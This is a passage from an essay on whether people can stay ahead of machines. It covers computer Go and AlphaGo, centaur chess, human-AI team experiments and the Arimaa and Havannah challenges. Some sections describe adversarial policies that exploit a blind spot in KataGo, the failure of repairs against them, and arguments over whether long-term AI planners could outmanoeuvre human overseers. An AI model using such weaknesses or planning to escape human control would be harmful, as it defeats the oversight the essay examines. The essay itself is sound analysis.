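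David Fotland, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, was one of them. His program, The Many Faces of Go, recognised about 1,100 patterns of stones and had about 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group. It used them to choose 5 or 10 moves to consider. Fotland told The New York Times that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a programmer had to make a program "play smart like a person".

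The same article quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study and a Go fan, as saying it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the game, "maybe even longer". His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. A Taiwanese foundation was offering $1.4 million for a program that beat a human champion by 2000, and programmers hoped it would extend the deadline by a century or two.

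In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom found a way to avoid judging positions at all. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explain the method, Monte Carlo tree search, in *Go-bot, go*. Starting from a given position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many thousands of times. If it wins 73 per cent of the random games that start with move A and 54 per cent of those that start with move B, A is probably better. The program uses these results to decide where to search next, so it explores promising lines deeply and mostly ignores the rest. A decade after Deep Blue's victory, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new algorithm could already take on strong human players.

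Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, made the boldest forecast. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Hsu wrote that engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion level within ten years, using much the same brute force that had worked in chess. The argument went roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary pruning cuts the effective number of moves per turn to about its square root. A further technique, which tests whether a position would still be good if the player passed, cuts it to about the fourth root.
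2. The fourth root of 200 is about 3.8, and the square root of 35 is about 5.9. With both techniques, the tree in Go would grow no faster than the tree in chess had grown with ordinary pruning alone.
3. Fights in Go are mostly local, so a program could work out once whether a group was alive and reuse the answer until something nearby changed.
4. Better chips, more of them, and ten years of further progress would each give a hundredfold increase in speed, which together make a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

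Hsu did not expect Monte Carlo methods to play a significant part. Numenware's blog post replying to him, *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, called them the most promising direction.

By 2014, programs were about as good as the best people on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, Coulom's program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone head start. Schaeffer and colleagues believed that programs would eventually match the human masters, but gave no date and noted that progress had slowed. Coulom, who said he did not like making predictions, told an interviewer that winning without a head start might take ten years, but it took two. The Go community in Korea had expected it to take a few generations, according to Youkyung Lee's *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016).

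Hut went wrong by judging how long programs would stay weak from how weak they already were. Hsu and the programmers asked what the programs lacked and whether anybody was making progress on it. The programmers also had a good measure of progress in the size of the head start a program needed, which shows how far it is from professional strength long before it can win an even game.

Hsu deserves only part of the credit for getting the date right. AlphaGo won within his ten years, but it used Monte Carlo search and neural networks, and nobody knows whether his design would have worked. The programmers had a better idea of the method but were too cautious about the date. They assumed the slow progress of the previous few years would continue, although one new idea had recently brought sudden progress in their field.

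### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo kept the tree search but used neural networks to choose which moves to examine and to help judge the resulting positions. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how DeepMind built it:

1. They trained a *policy network* on 30 million positions from an online Go server. Given a position, it assigns a probability to each legal move, according to how likely a strong human player is to choose it. It picked the expert's actual move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier system.
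2. They had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins. The new version beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. Without looking ahead at all, it also won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.
3. They trained a *value network* to estimate who will win from a given position, using 30 million positions from separate games of self-play. An earlier attempt had used many positions from the same human games, and the network had memorised the results instead of learning to judge.
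4. They combined the networks with tree search.

In the search, AlphaGo repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*).

Here *Q* is the average result the search has found for the move so far, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose for simplicity that *u* equals *P*/(1 + *N*). A natural-looking move has *P* = 0.60, and after 11 tries its average is 0.50, so it scores 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55. An odd-looking move has *P* = 0.10, and after one try its average is 0.52, so it scores 0.52 + 0.05 = 0.57. The search tries the odd move next. Human habits therefore influence the search strongly at first, but less as results come in.

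When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quickly played game. When the search ends, it plays the move it has explored most often.

In its first match against a professional, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Silver and colleagues suggest this is perhaps closer to how people play. It is certainly closer to what Dreyfus called zeroing in, because the policy network singles out a few moves before any counting begins. Deep Blue won without this ability, so a defender of human intuition could say that chess had not really tested intuition, but could not say the same of Go.

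### The matches

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a head start.

DeepMind then challenged Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 international titles. In February 2016 Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Judging from the October games, he thought the program was still slightly weaker than he was and had not had enough time to improve, though a match in a year or two would be hard to predict. The day before the match he was less sure of winning 5–0. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*, he remained confident because it seemed hard for AI to catch up with human intuition "yet". But DeepMind had since explained the algorithm to him, and he now thought the program might have acquired some intuition. He also expected machines to defeat human players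 some day.

AlphaGo won the match 4–1 in Seoul in March. One of the match's two famous moves was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game, a stone on the fifth line from the edge when players normally prefer the third or fourth at that stage. DeepMind reported that the policy network had put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had learned from human games how people play, but its search selected a move they would rarely make. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a running account of the match by the head of DeepMind, quotes the American professional Michael Redmond calling the game beautiful and innovative. The Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk attributed Lee's defeat to mistakes he made when short of time, so the win should not be credited to move 37 alone.

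Lee won the fourth game, after he had already lost the match. The policy network rated his 78th move, a stone wedged between two of AlphaGo's in the centre, about as unlikely as move 37 had been. AlphaGo replied with a mistake. DeepMind later said that the value network still gave the program about a 70 per cent chance of winning at that point, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

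This was a real human success against a stronger opponent. Lee also had an advantage that people facing a learning machine usually lack. He could study AlphaGo from one game to the next, but AlphaGo did not learn during the match because it needed thousands of games to improve. After Lee's win, the Korean commentator Song Taegon thought Lee could now read the program better and expected a much closer final game. Lee lost that game, though it was close.

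Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, said before the Seoul match that AlphaGo could not beat him. During the match he said that AlphaGo "is weaker than me" and that he did not want to play it in case it copied his style, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGO AI to take on the reigning Go world champion* (2016). He had put his chances at about 60 per cent. China Daily's *Top Go player ponders AlphaGo matchup* (2016) reported that after Lee's defeat he still believed he could win, but knew his chances were shrinking because the program kept learning.

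They met in Wuzhen in May 2017, and AlphaGo won 3–0. Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reported that he finished with 13 minutes left, while AlphaGo had used less than half of its time. The margin is a poor measure of how close he came to winning, because AlphaGo tried to maximise its chance of winning rather than the size of its lead.

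Lee and Ke both said that the program was improving and that time was against them, and neither claimed that machines would never win. But both judged the program by games it had already played. The games Lee relied on were five months old when his match began, and Ke's figure of 60 per cent was for a program that had more than a year to improve before they played. In January 2017, before Ke's match, a newer version beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games. Anyone judging a learning machine by its past results needs to allow for what it has learned since, and even people who know this tend to allow too little.

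### Learning without human games

After the Seoul match, one could still argue that AlphaGo's intuition came from humans, since its training had begun with millions of positions from human games. The original network, trained to imitate human moves, even worked better inside the search than the stronger one trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider variety of promising moves.

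In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a new program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. They gave it the rules, and it began with random play. At each turn, a tree search guided by a single network usually found better moves than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices more closely and predict the winner more accurately, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

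During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. For comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

Fotland was therefore right that a good program would have to recognise patterns and consider a small selection of moves. AlphaGo won that way rather than by brute force. But he was wrong to conclude that programmers would have to make a program play like a person, and he spent years writing down what people know about Go. DeepMind's programmers instead wrote a procedure for learning, and the version that learned nothing from people was stronger and played less like them. Hut's estimate of a century might have been sensible if somebody had needed to put all of that human knowledge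 into words first.

AlphaGo Zero is also a clearer counterexample to the designer argument than Samuel's checkers program. Samuel chose the features his program weighed, whereas DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero no advice about strategy.

### What players learned from the programs

Jianlun Qian, who taught Go to young children in Wuzhen, feared after Lee's defeat that AI would be the end of the game. Qian told MIT Technology Review (*China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future*) that by the time Ke lost, he had become indifferent to the results and was thinking about "how to use AI to help us".

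There is good evidence that it did help. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a modern Go program to compare the player's chance of winning with the chance after the program's preferred move. A smaller gap meant a better decision. Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before in the same position, and these new moves were better than the new moves of earlier years.

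The study covers a whole profession over seven decades, which makes it much stronger evidence than any single game. One weakness is that it uses a program's judgement as the standard of good play, so part of the improvement could be players learning to agree with programs. That standard is still sensible, since the programs beat all human players.

The result counts against the fear that people stop thinking once a machine surpasses them. It supports the pace argument less, because professionals improved by studying the machines after losing to them, and they did not catch up. People supervising a machine must understand its actions in time, but a Go player can take years to understand a move that a program made in seconds.

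### A superhuman program with a blind spot

A ladder in Go is a zigzag chase that can run right across the board, and Good had explained it to New Scientist's readers along with the rules. Human beginners learn it almost at once, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only much later in its training. A program can evidently be far better than people overall and still lack something that people find easy.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for gaps of this kind in KataGo, a free program much stronger than any human player. They trained a second program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it only for winning. It learned to win more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards.

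The second program won by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the program's own small groups, then surrounding the ring from the outside. As the ring ran out of empty neighbouring points, KataGo went on treating it as safe until it was too late to save, then lost the whole ring at once.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur on the research team, learned to do the trick himself. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs.

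This result counts against the view that people are helpless once a machine outplays them, because an amateur beat a program that the world champion could not. But the win took software as well as people. People decided to search for a weakness, their program found one after more than a million games, and a person then understood it well enough to repeat it.

The attackers' circumstances were also unusually favourable. They had their own copy of KataGo, which did not change while they worked, and losing a game had no consequences. In the terms used earlier for Wiener's argument, the time *m* before anything irreversible happened was unlimited. People who face a machine acting in the world may not get a million attempts, or even a second one.

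The trick also causes a problem for the people on the other side, who want to rely on the machine. KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), tested how well this and two other repairs worked:

| Repair | How often a newly trained attacker won |
|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to KataGo's training | 91 per cent |
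| Nine rounds of training the program against new attackers in turn | 81 per cent |
| Replacing the network with one of a different design | 78 per cent |

Some of these repairs stopped the known attacks, but none stopped an attacker newly trained against the repaired program. Most of the successful new attacks were variants of the ring. Those tests are two years old, and networks trained since then may resist attacks better.

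Such a fault ought to be easy to fix in Go, because the rules never change, the result of every game is clear, and developers can generate as many practice games as their computing resources allow. Levy's method against chess programs stopped working as the programs searched further ahead, but KataGo was already far stronger than human players when Pelrine beat it, so general skill had not removed the weakness. Like Ashby's designer, KataGo's developers did not choose the methods that their machine ended up with. They could switch it off at any time and knew exactly what it was getting wrong, but they had not found a reliable way to correct the error.

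## Does a person working with a machine stay ahead of the machine alone?

Pelrine's wins over KataGo required both a person and a program. According to the partnership argument, which generalises from successes like these, a person and a machine together will always beat the machine alone because people and machines are good at different things.

### Licklider's temporary partnership

The classic statement of the idea is *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He compared the partnership between people and computers to the one between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce and is the insect's only source of food.

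His evidence was a record he had kept of his own working hours in 1957, which he admitted was a small sample. About 85 per cent of what he counted as thinking time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He proposed giving this clerical work to computers. People would set the goals, think of hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare situations that a program did not provide for.

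Licklider expected a person and a computer together to work "much more effectively than man alone", but he did not promise that they would always outdo the machine alone. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually surpass the brain at most of what it does, and he expected the partnership to fill "a fairly long interim" before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not by themselves do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That would leave about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He qualified even his prediction that people would set the goals, saying they would do so "at least in the early years".

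So Licklider's paper supports the idea of a temporary partnership between people and machines. The claim that the partnership will last forever needs another argument, and for a time chess seemed to provide one.

### Amateurs with three computers

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov invented Advanced Chess, in which each player uses a computer during the game. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled hoping for "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". In June 1998 he played an Advanced Chess match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but the match with computers ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating, which suggests that they helped the player who calculated less well more than they helped him.

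Freestyle chess went further and let teams use any help they liked. Players call a team of people and engines a centaur. In June 2005 two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online freestyle tournament using three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that in the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2½ to 1½, although he had a strong colleague and computers of his own.

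Some of their opponents had chess ratings about 1,000 points higher. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game. A 1,000-point gap gives 0.003, or about one win in 300 games. Many spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked at most three moves to consider, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then explored different lines, and they compared how two engines, Shredder and Fritz, evaluated the results. They had prepared their openings thoroughly, partly by playing hundreds of engine games, and they knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged. In the third game of the final, nearly every engine rated a quiet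 pawn move best on move 23. They moved their queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to displace his own queen before advancing his central pawns, and they won the game.

The teams also did better than machines playing alone. Two versions of Hydra, a chess machine with special hardware and up to 32 processors, went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). One engine reached the knockout stage without human help, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine completely outclassed it there, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

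Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. People have repeated this conclusion ever since, and *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reproduces the passage of his essay in which it appears.

This is a lot to conclude from one tournament. Cramton and Stephen won the final by a single game, and they said they had nearly lost an earlier match. They did have a process that can be described, so "better process" doesn't just mean that they won. But much of that process was knowing the weaknesses of particular programs, especially the limits on how far ahead they could search, and this knowledge loses its value when programmers fix those weaknesses.

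### When the engines caught up

Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who ran several of these events, reviewed the results from 2005 to 2008 in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). He reported that the centaurs had generally done better than the engines, most clearly in tournaments where they knew their opponents in advance and could prepare for them. The engines had still won some spectacular games and drawn many others.

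The best published comparison comes from the 2014 tournament, in which thirty participants could choose before each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played engines 96 times, winning 24 games, losing 13 and drawing 59, for a score of 53½ to 42½.

That is a lead of about one point in every ten games, and some of it was luck. The centaurs had the white pieces, an advantage, in 54 of the games. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black, so with equal numbers of each they would have scored about 54 per cent, equivalent to some 30 rating points. If the two sides were equally strong, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 would still happen by chance roughly one time in ten.

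The engines also differed in hardware. Two participants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine on unusually powerful computers, and in 30 games against centaurs it won 4, lost 4 and drew 22. The centaurs' whole lead therefore came from their games against the other engines. A better computer apparently helped an engine about as much as a human partner did.

Nickel thought people could still help by deciding how long to analyse, comparing programs that disagreed, and choosing between moves that an engine rated equally. But they also lost time on the clock, misread the analysis and made mistakes operating the software. In one game a player trusted several engines that rated two moves as equal, and chose the one that led to a drawn ending. When Nickel tested engines on the position afterwards, Stockfish found in about three minutes that the other move won.

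By 2017 the difference between centaurs and engines had almost disappeared, and choosing to play as a centaur had become a matter of style rather than strength. A $20,000 tournament that year drew a larger field of both. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum discussion by Ozymandias and Steamhammer, gives unofficial tables calculated by Ozymandias, one of the players. After 20 rounds the two best engine players had 11½ points each and the best centaurs had 11, with 85 to 90 per cent of their games drawn. Some of the weakest entrants were also centaurs. In *$20,000 ICUC*, by Thomas A. Anderson, Cumnor and Ozymandias, Ozymandias still believed that a centaur played slightly better than an engine, but called the gap at the top "negligible".

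Patrik Schoupal, one of the leading centaurs, wrote more bluntly later in the same discussion (*$20,000 ICUC*) that engines could now draw a game by themselves and that no human could suggest anything they had not already found. He was thinking of giving up. Several players complained that mouse slips and lost connections were starting to decide who won.

Engines playing alone were close to the human-engine teams by 2014 and, as far as anyone could measure, level with them by 2017. The tournaments do not establish that engines have passed the teams, and engines probably could not pass a careful team by much, since a person can always play the engine's move. But a person who cannot improve on the engine's moves can still make errors. The partnership's clear advantage in chess lasted about ten years, the shortest period Licklider had suggested.

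### What drawn games show

Correspondence chess players may take days or weeks over a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. If human judgement adds anything to an engine's analysis, it should show in their games. The table gives results from five ICCF world championship finals.

| Final | Started | Games drawn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26th | 2010 | 110 of 135 | 81.5 per cent |
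| 27th | 2011 | 120 of 136 | 88.2 per cent |
| 28th | 2013 | 109 of 121, with 15 unfinished | 90.1 per cent |
| 32nd | 2020 | 119 of 136 | 87.5 per cent |
| 33rd | 2022 | 126 of 136 | 92.6 per cent |

The figures for the three earliest finals come from *Correspondence Chess* (Nickel, 2015), an open letter asking the federation to do something about draws. The last two rows understate the trend. *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a tally on a chess forum, shows that one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final. Of the 120 games that didn't involve that player, 116 were draws.

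All ten wins in the 33rd final resulted from the sudden death of one competitor, the former world champion A. S. Dronov, rather than from better play (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The ten players who received those wins had drawn all their other games, so they shared the title.

About 95 per cent of games between top-rated players in International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) events end in draws. At that rate, a player who won every decisive game would still score only 52.5 per cent. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, a paper on the new rating system that the ICCF asked for, attributes the high draw rate largely to engines. By November 2025 the rate was around 98 per cent in many tournaments. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, announced a trial of a scoring system that gives extra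 credit for a draw with more pieces left.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, has described how people used to beat opponents who had engines. In one game from his *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), engines preferred a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn ending. Edwards found a different rook move that led to a winnable ending, though the win was too many moves away for the engines of the time to calculate. He tried a similar approach in the 32nd final, with a four-step plan to lure a pawn forward. After 71 moves he judged that the next step would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. He tried another plan, but the game was still drawn. He won the title with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error.

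The draw rate is weaker evidence against the partnership argument than it may seem. Both players in a correspondence game have engines, so the results compare one human-engine team with another, not with an engine alone. Chess is also probably a draw with best play, and if so, neither a person nor a better engine could improve on near-perfect moves. The record does show that skill at working with an engine, which once separated the best correspondence players from the rest, now hardly affects the results.

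### Experiments outside chess

Most work is unlike chess, so the result from chess may not carry over. The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 comparisons. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together.

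The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
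| The same, for tasks that involved making a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |

Teams of a person and an AI beat people working alone by a good margin, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, they were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. A plausible explanation for the difference is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine.

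The gain on creative tasks is less certain, because it was not statistically distinguishable from zero and only about a tenth of the comparisons involved such tasks. In nearly all the experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Dividing the work differently might produce better results, so the averages describe only the arrangements that had been tested.

The meta-analysis ended just as conversational AI was becoming widely used. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested later language models with 1,298 members of the public in Britain. Participants read a medical scenario and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent of cases,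 no better than people who used whatever source they liked.

Most of that loss occurred in conversation, because people left out important details or did not act on good suggestions. The participants were not doctors, and the models date from 2024, so the size of the gap may have changed. But a model with more information would not have closed the gap by itself, since these models could already give nearly all the correct answers.

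#### Three groups, not two

Reports that AI helps experts often don't compare experts using AI with AI alone, which is the comparison the partnership argument needs. In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in The Lancet. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut the reading workload by 44 per cent.

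The trial is excellent evidence for using AI in screening, but it had no group in which AI read the scans alone. If AI alone would have detected 75 per cent of the cancers with the same number of false alarms, the radiologists improved on the machine's results, but if it would have detected 85 per cent, they made them worse. The trial's results are compatible with either figure, so they support Licklider's claim about people alone but don't show whether a person working with a machine does better than the machine alone.

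Similarly, nobody has reported how the AI systems that people guided to mathematical proofs in 2026 would have done on the same problems without guidance.

### When does a person add something?

A simple calculation shows how a weaker partner can help or do harm. Suppose a machine answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70 correctly, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 34 questions, and the machine will be right on 27 of those, or about 79 per cent.

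A person who knows nothing else should therefore always accept the machine's answer, and the pair will score 90 per cent, the same as the machine alone. If the person keeps their own answer in a random half of the disagreements, the score falls to 80 per cent. This is one way a team can do better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone, as many did in the meta-analysis.

Private information changes the result. Suppose that on a fifth of the questions the person knows something the machine does not, such as what a patient said on the telephone, and is right 98 per cent of the time on those. If the person decides these cases and defers on the rest, and the machine is equally accurate on both groups, the pair scores

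0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 98 = 91.6 per cent.

But the person has to recognise which questions these are. The advantage also disappears if somebody gives the machine the same information, or if the machine improves to 99 per cent without it.

Independent errors help when somebody can settle disagreements with a further check, such as a laboratory test. The person and the machine are both wrong on only 3 per cent of the questions, so reliably checking every disagreement would raise the score to 97 per cent. If the person missed every question the machine missed, perhaps because both relied on the same faulty source, checking disagreements would not reveal those errors and the score would stay at 90 per cent. The second checker does not have to be human, because another engine can make different errors too. This is also why the freestyle players compared several engines.

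Setting goals is a more durable contribution, but chess cannot measure it because the rules already define winning. A patient choosing between treatments knows which side effects they would rather live with. A more accurate machine may predict that preference better, but it does not make the preference unnecessary. However, people can state a goal at the start and then leave, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory did. The need for someone to choose the goal therefore does not guarantee that anyone will be able to correct the machine later.

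The partnership argument relies on the control step. In 2017 the human in a centaur team could still refuse any move the engine suggested, though refusing rarely helped, so people can keep a veto after they have stopped improving the result. But if overruling the machine usually makes things worse, people who compete with one another have a reason to stop doing it, and they would then rarely use the control they have in theory.

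### Short-term tools against long-term planners

More recently, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Ben Edelman, then a doctoral student there, applied the partnership argument directly to control in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). They were replying to the fear that AI systems with long-term goals of their own could outmanoeuvre people. They argued that such a system should be compared with people who have AI tools, including superhuman ones for short tasks such as writing code or analysing data, rather than with unaided people.

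Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The further ahead one plans in the real world, the more the outcome depends on events that nobody can predict.
2. So extra processing power brings smaller and smaller gains as plans get longer.
3. People can use AI tools for the short tasks, where extra processing power does bring large gains.
4. So an AI system that plans for the long term would have no decisive advantage over people with these tools.

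As evidence for the second step, they noted that heads of companies and governments do not stand out in cognitive ability as much as one would expect if it helped greatly with long-term strategy. This is suggestive, but leaders get their jobs for many other reasons, and the range of human ability is narrow, so a small effect within that range is weak evidence about a machine far outside it.

A long-term AI planner can use the same short-term tools as people, so those tools give people no advantage over it. If the AI plans better, people can keep up only if better planning brings little benefit or they have some other advantage, such as legal authority or possession of the computers. A person coordinating many fast tools may also become the slowest part of the team.

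Barak and Edelman gave no dates, but people can still test their argument. It implies that AI's advantage should be greatest on short tasks with quick feedback and shrink as tasks get longer. AI has indeed become very strong at short tasks, but the tasks it can handle have also become much longer since 2022. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is longer than many people expected, though still short compared with the years over which companies and governments plan.

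The argument also implies that developers could get most of the economic benefit of AI from short-term tools, and would have less reason to build systems that pursue goals over long periods. But developers have put a great deal of effort into agents that work for longer with less direction. This shows that they see value in longer tasks, though not that such agents plan better than people with tools.

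Nobody has tested the central prediction, that people with short-term AI tools will match a long-term AI planner in business, politics or war. Chess is the closest thing to a test, and in chess the human advantage in long-term planning disappeared as engines improved. Barak and Edelman could fairly reply that chess has no hidden information or chance events, so calculating further ahead keeps helping for longer than it would in the real world. But that objection also means that the freestyle chess victories of 2005 were never evidence for their view.

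## Can people keep inventing tasks that machines cannot do?

Chess and Go were centuries old when people began using them to test machines, so nobody had designed them to be hard for computers. After 1997, several people tried to design tasks that were hard for computers. Their attempts are the closest thing to an experimental test of the reserved-ability argument. If only people have some ability, a designer who understands machines and can choose any task should be able to find one that requires it, and machines should keep failing that task.

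### Arimaa and Havannah

Omar Syed, an American computer engineer, began designing the board game Arimaa after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. People play it with a chess set, and according to ChessBase, Syed wanted rules simple enough for his four-year-old son Aamir. On each turn, a player takes up to four steps, each moving a piece to a neighbouring square. Strong pieces can push, pull or freeze weaker ones, and a player wins by getting a rabbit, the weakest piece, to the far side.

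Syed and Syed (2003) presented Arimaa as a game that would be difficult for brute-force search, the method that had won at chess. The four steps in a turn can be combined in so many ways that a player has about 17,000 legal moves on average, compared with about 35 in chess. A program that looks ahead one move and one reply must therefore examine about 289 million positions in Arimaa and about 1,200 in chess.

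David Wu, who wrote the program that eventually won the prize, thought this explanation incomplete, since people also have to cope with all those moves. In *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, he adds that pieces move only one square at a time, so the board changes slowly and a person can plan ahead. Captures are also hard to force, which means long stretches of a game depend on judgement.

Syed offered a prize of at least $10,000, available until 2020, for a program that could run on an ordinary computer and beat three chosen human players in a match of Arimaa. The game's website expressed confidence that Arimaa would "continue to be the domain of humans for years to come". The designers expected people to stay ahead until at least 2020, but they also warned that the time could be much shorter if AI came closer to the way people play.

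David Fotland, the Go programmer, entered early. He told Emediawire, a press release service, that he had expected to win because the game was new and nobody played it well yet. For a while his program was at least as strong as any person. Then the human players improved quickly and developed strategic ideas that he found very difficult to program. They pulled ahead of the machine and stayed ahead for about ten years, which is good evidence for the pace argument.

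From 2004 to 2014 people won every annual match, by 82 games to 15 in total. The score in 2014 was 7–2, the same as in 2009. On 18 April 2015 Wu's program, Sharp, won 7–2. Little in the earlier match results suggested this would happen, but Wu's private tests had shown large gains. Against its own older versions, Sharp gained about 200 rating points before the 2014 competition and another 400 before the next. A 400-point advantage means odds of about ten to one. Wu thought Sharp had probably also been lucky and was not yet clearly dominant over the best players.

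Sharp won with an improved version of the chess method, so the designers had been wrong about what it would take. It used alpha-beta search, learned from expert games which moves to examine first, and searched the less promising ones less deeply. Wu also dealt with a trick that people had used to rescue lost games. A player would give away several pieces to start a sudden race for the far side in one corner, and the program would happily take the pieces. Sharp instead estimated its chance of winning as

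*g* + *p*(1 − *g* − *s*),

where *g* and *s* are the chances that Sharp or its opponent soon wins such a race, and *p* is Sharp's chance of winning if neither does. Suppose that taking the pieces makes *p* 0.95 but lets *s* rise to 0.40, while a cautious move gives 0.80 and 0.05. With *g* at zero, the greedy move is worth 0.57 and the cautious one 0.76, so Sharp declines the gift. (Wu later wrote KataGo, the Go program that an amateur beat by a trick of a different kind.)

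Christian Freeling, a Dutch game designer, made a bolder prediction about his own game, Havannah, in which players try to form a ring or connect parts of the edge of a hexagonal board. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he bet €1,000 in a 2002 open letter that no program would beat him even once in a ten-game match within ten years. He played three programs in October 2012, which all used Monte Carlo tree search, the method that had transformed computer Go. MindSports, a games website, gives the score as 7–3 to Freeling, so he lost the bet.

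Both outcomes depended heavily on the terms. The machine won one game out of eight in 2005, which would have ended the Arimaa challenge if a single loss had been enough to settle it. Freeling would have kept his money if he had bet only on winning the match. He also made the bet four years before anyone published the method that beat him.

### Telling people from programs

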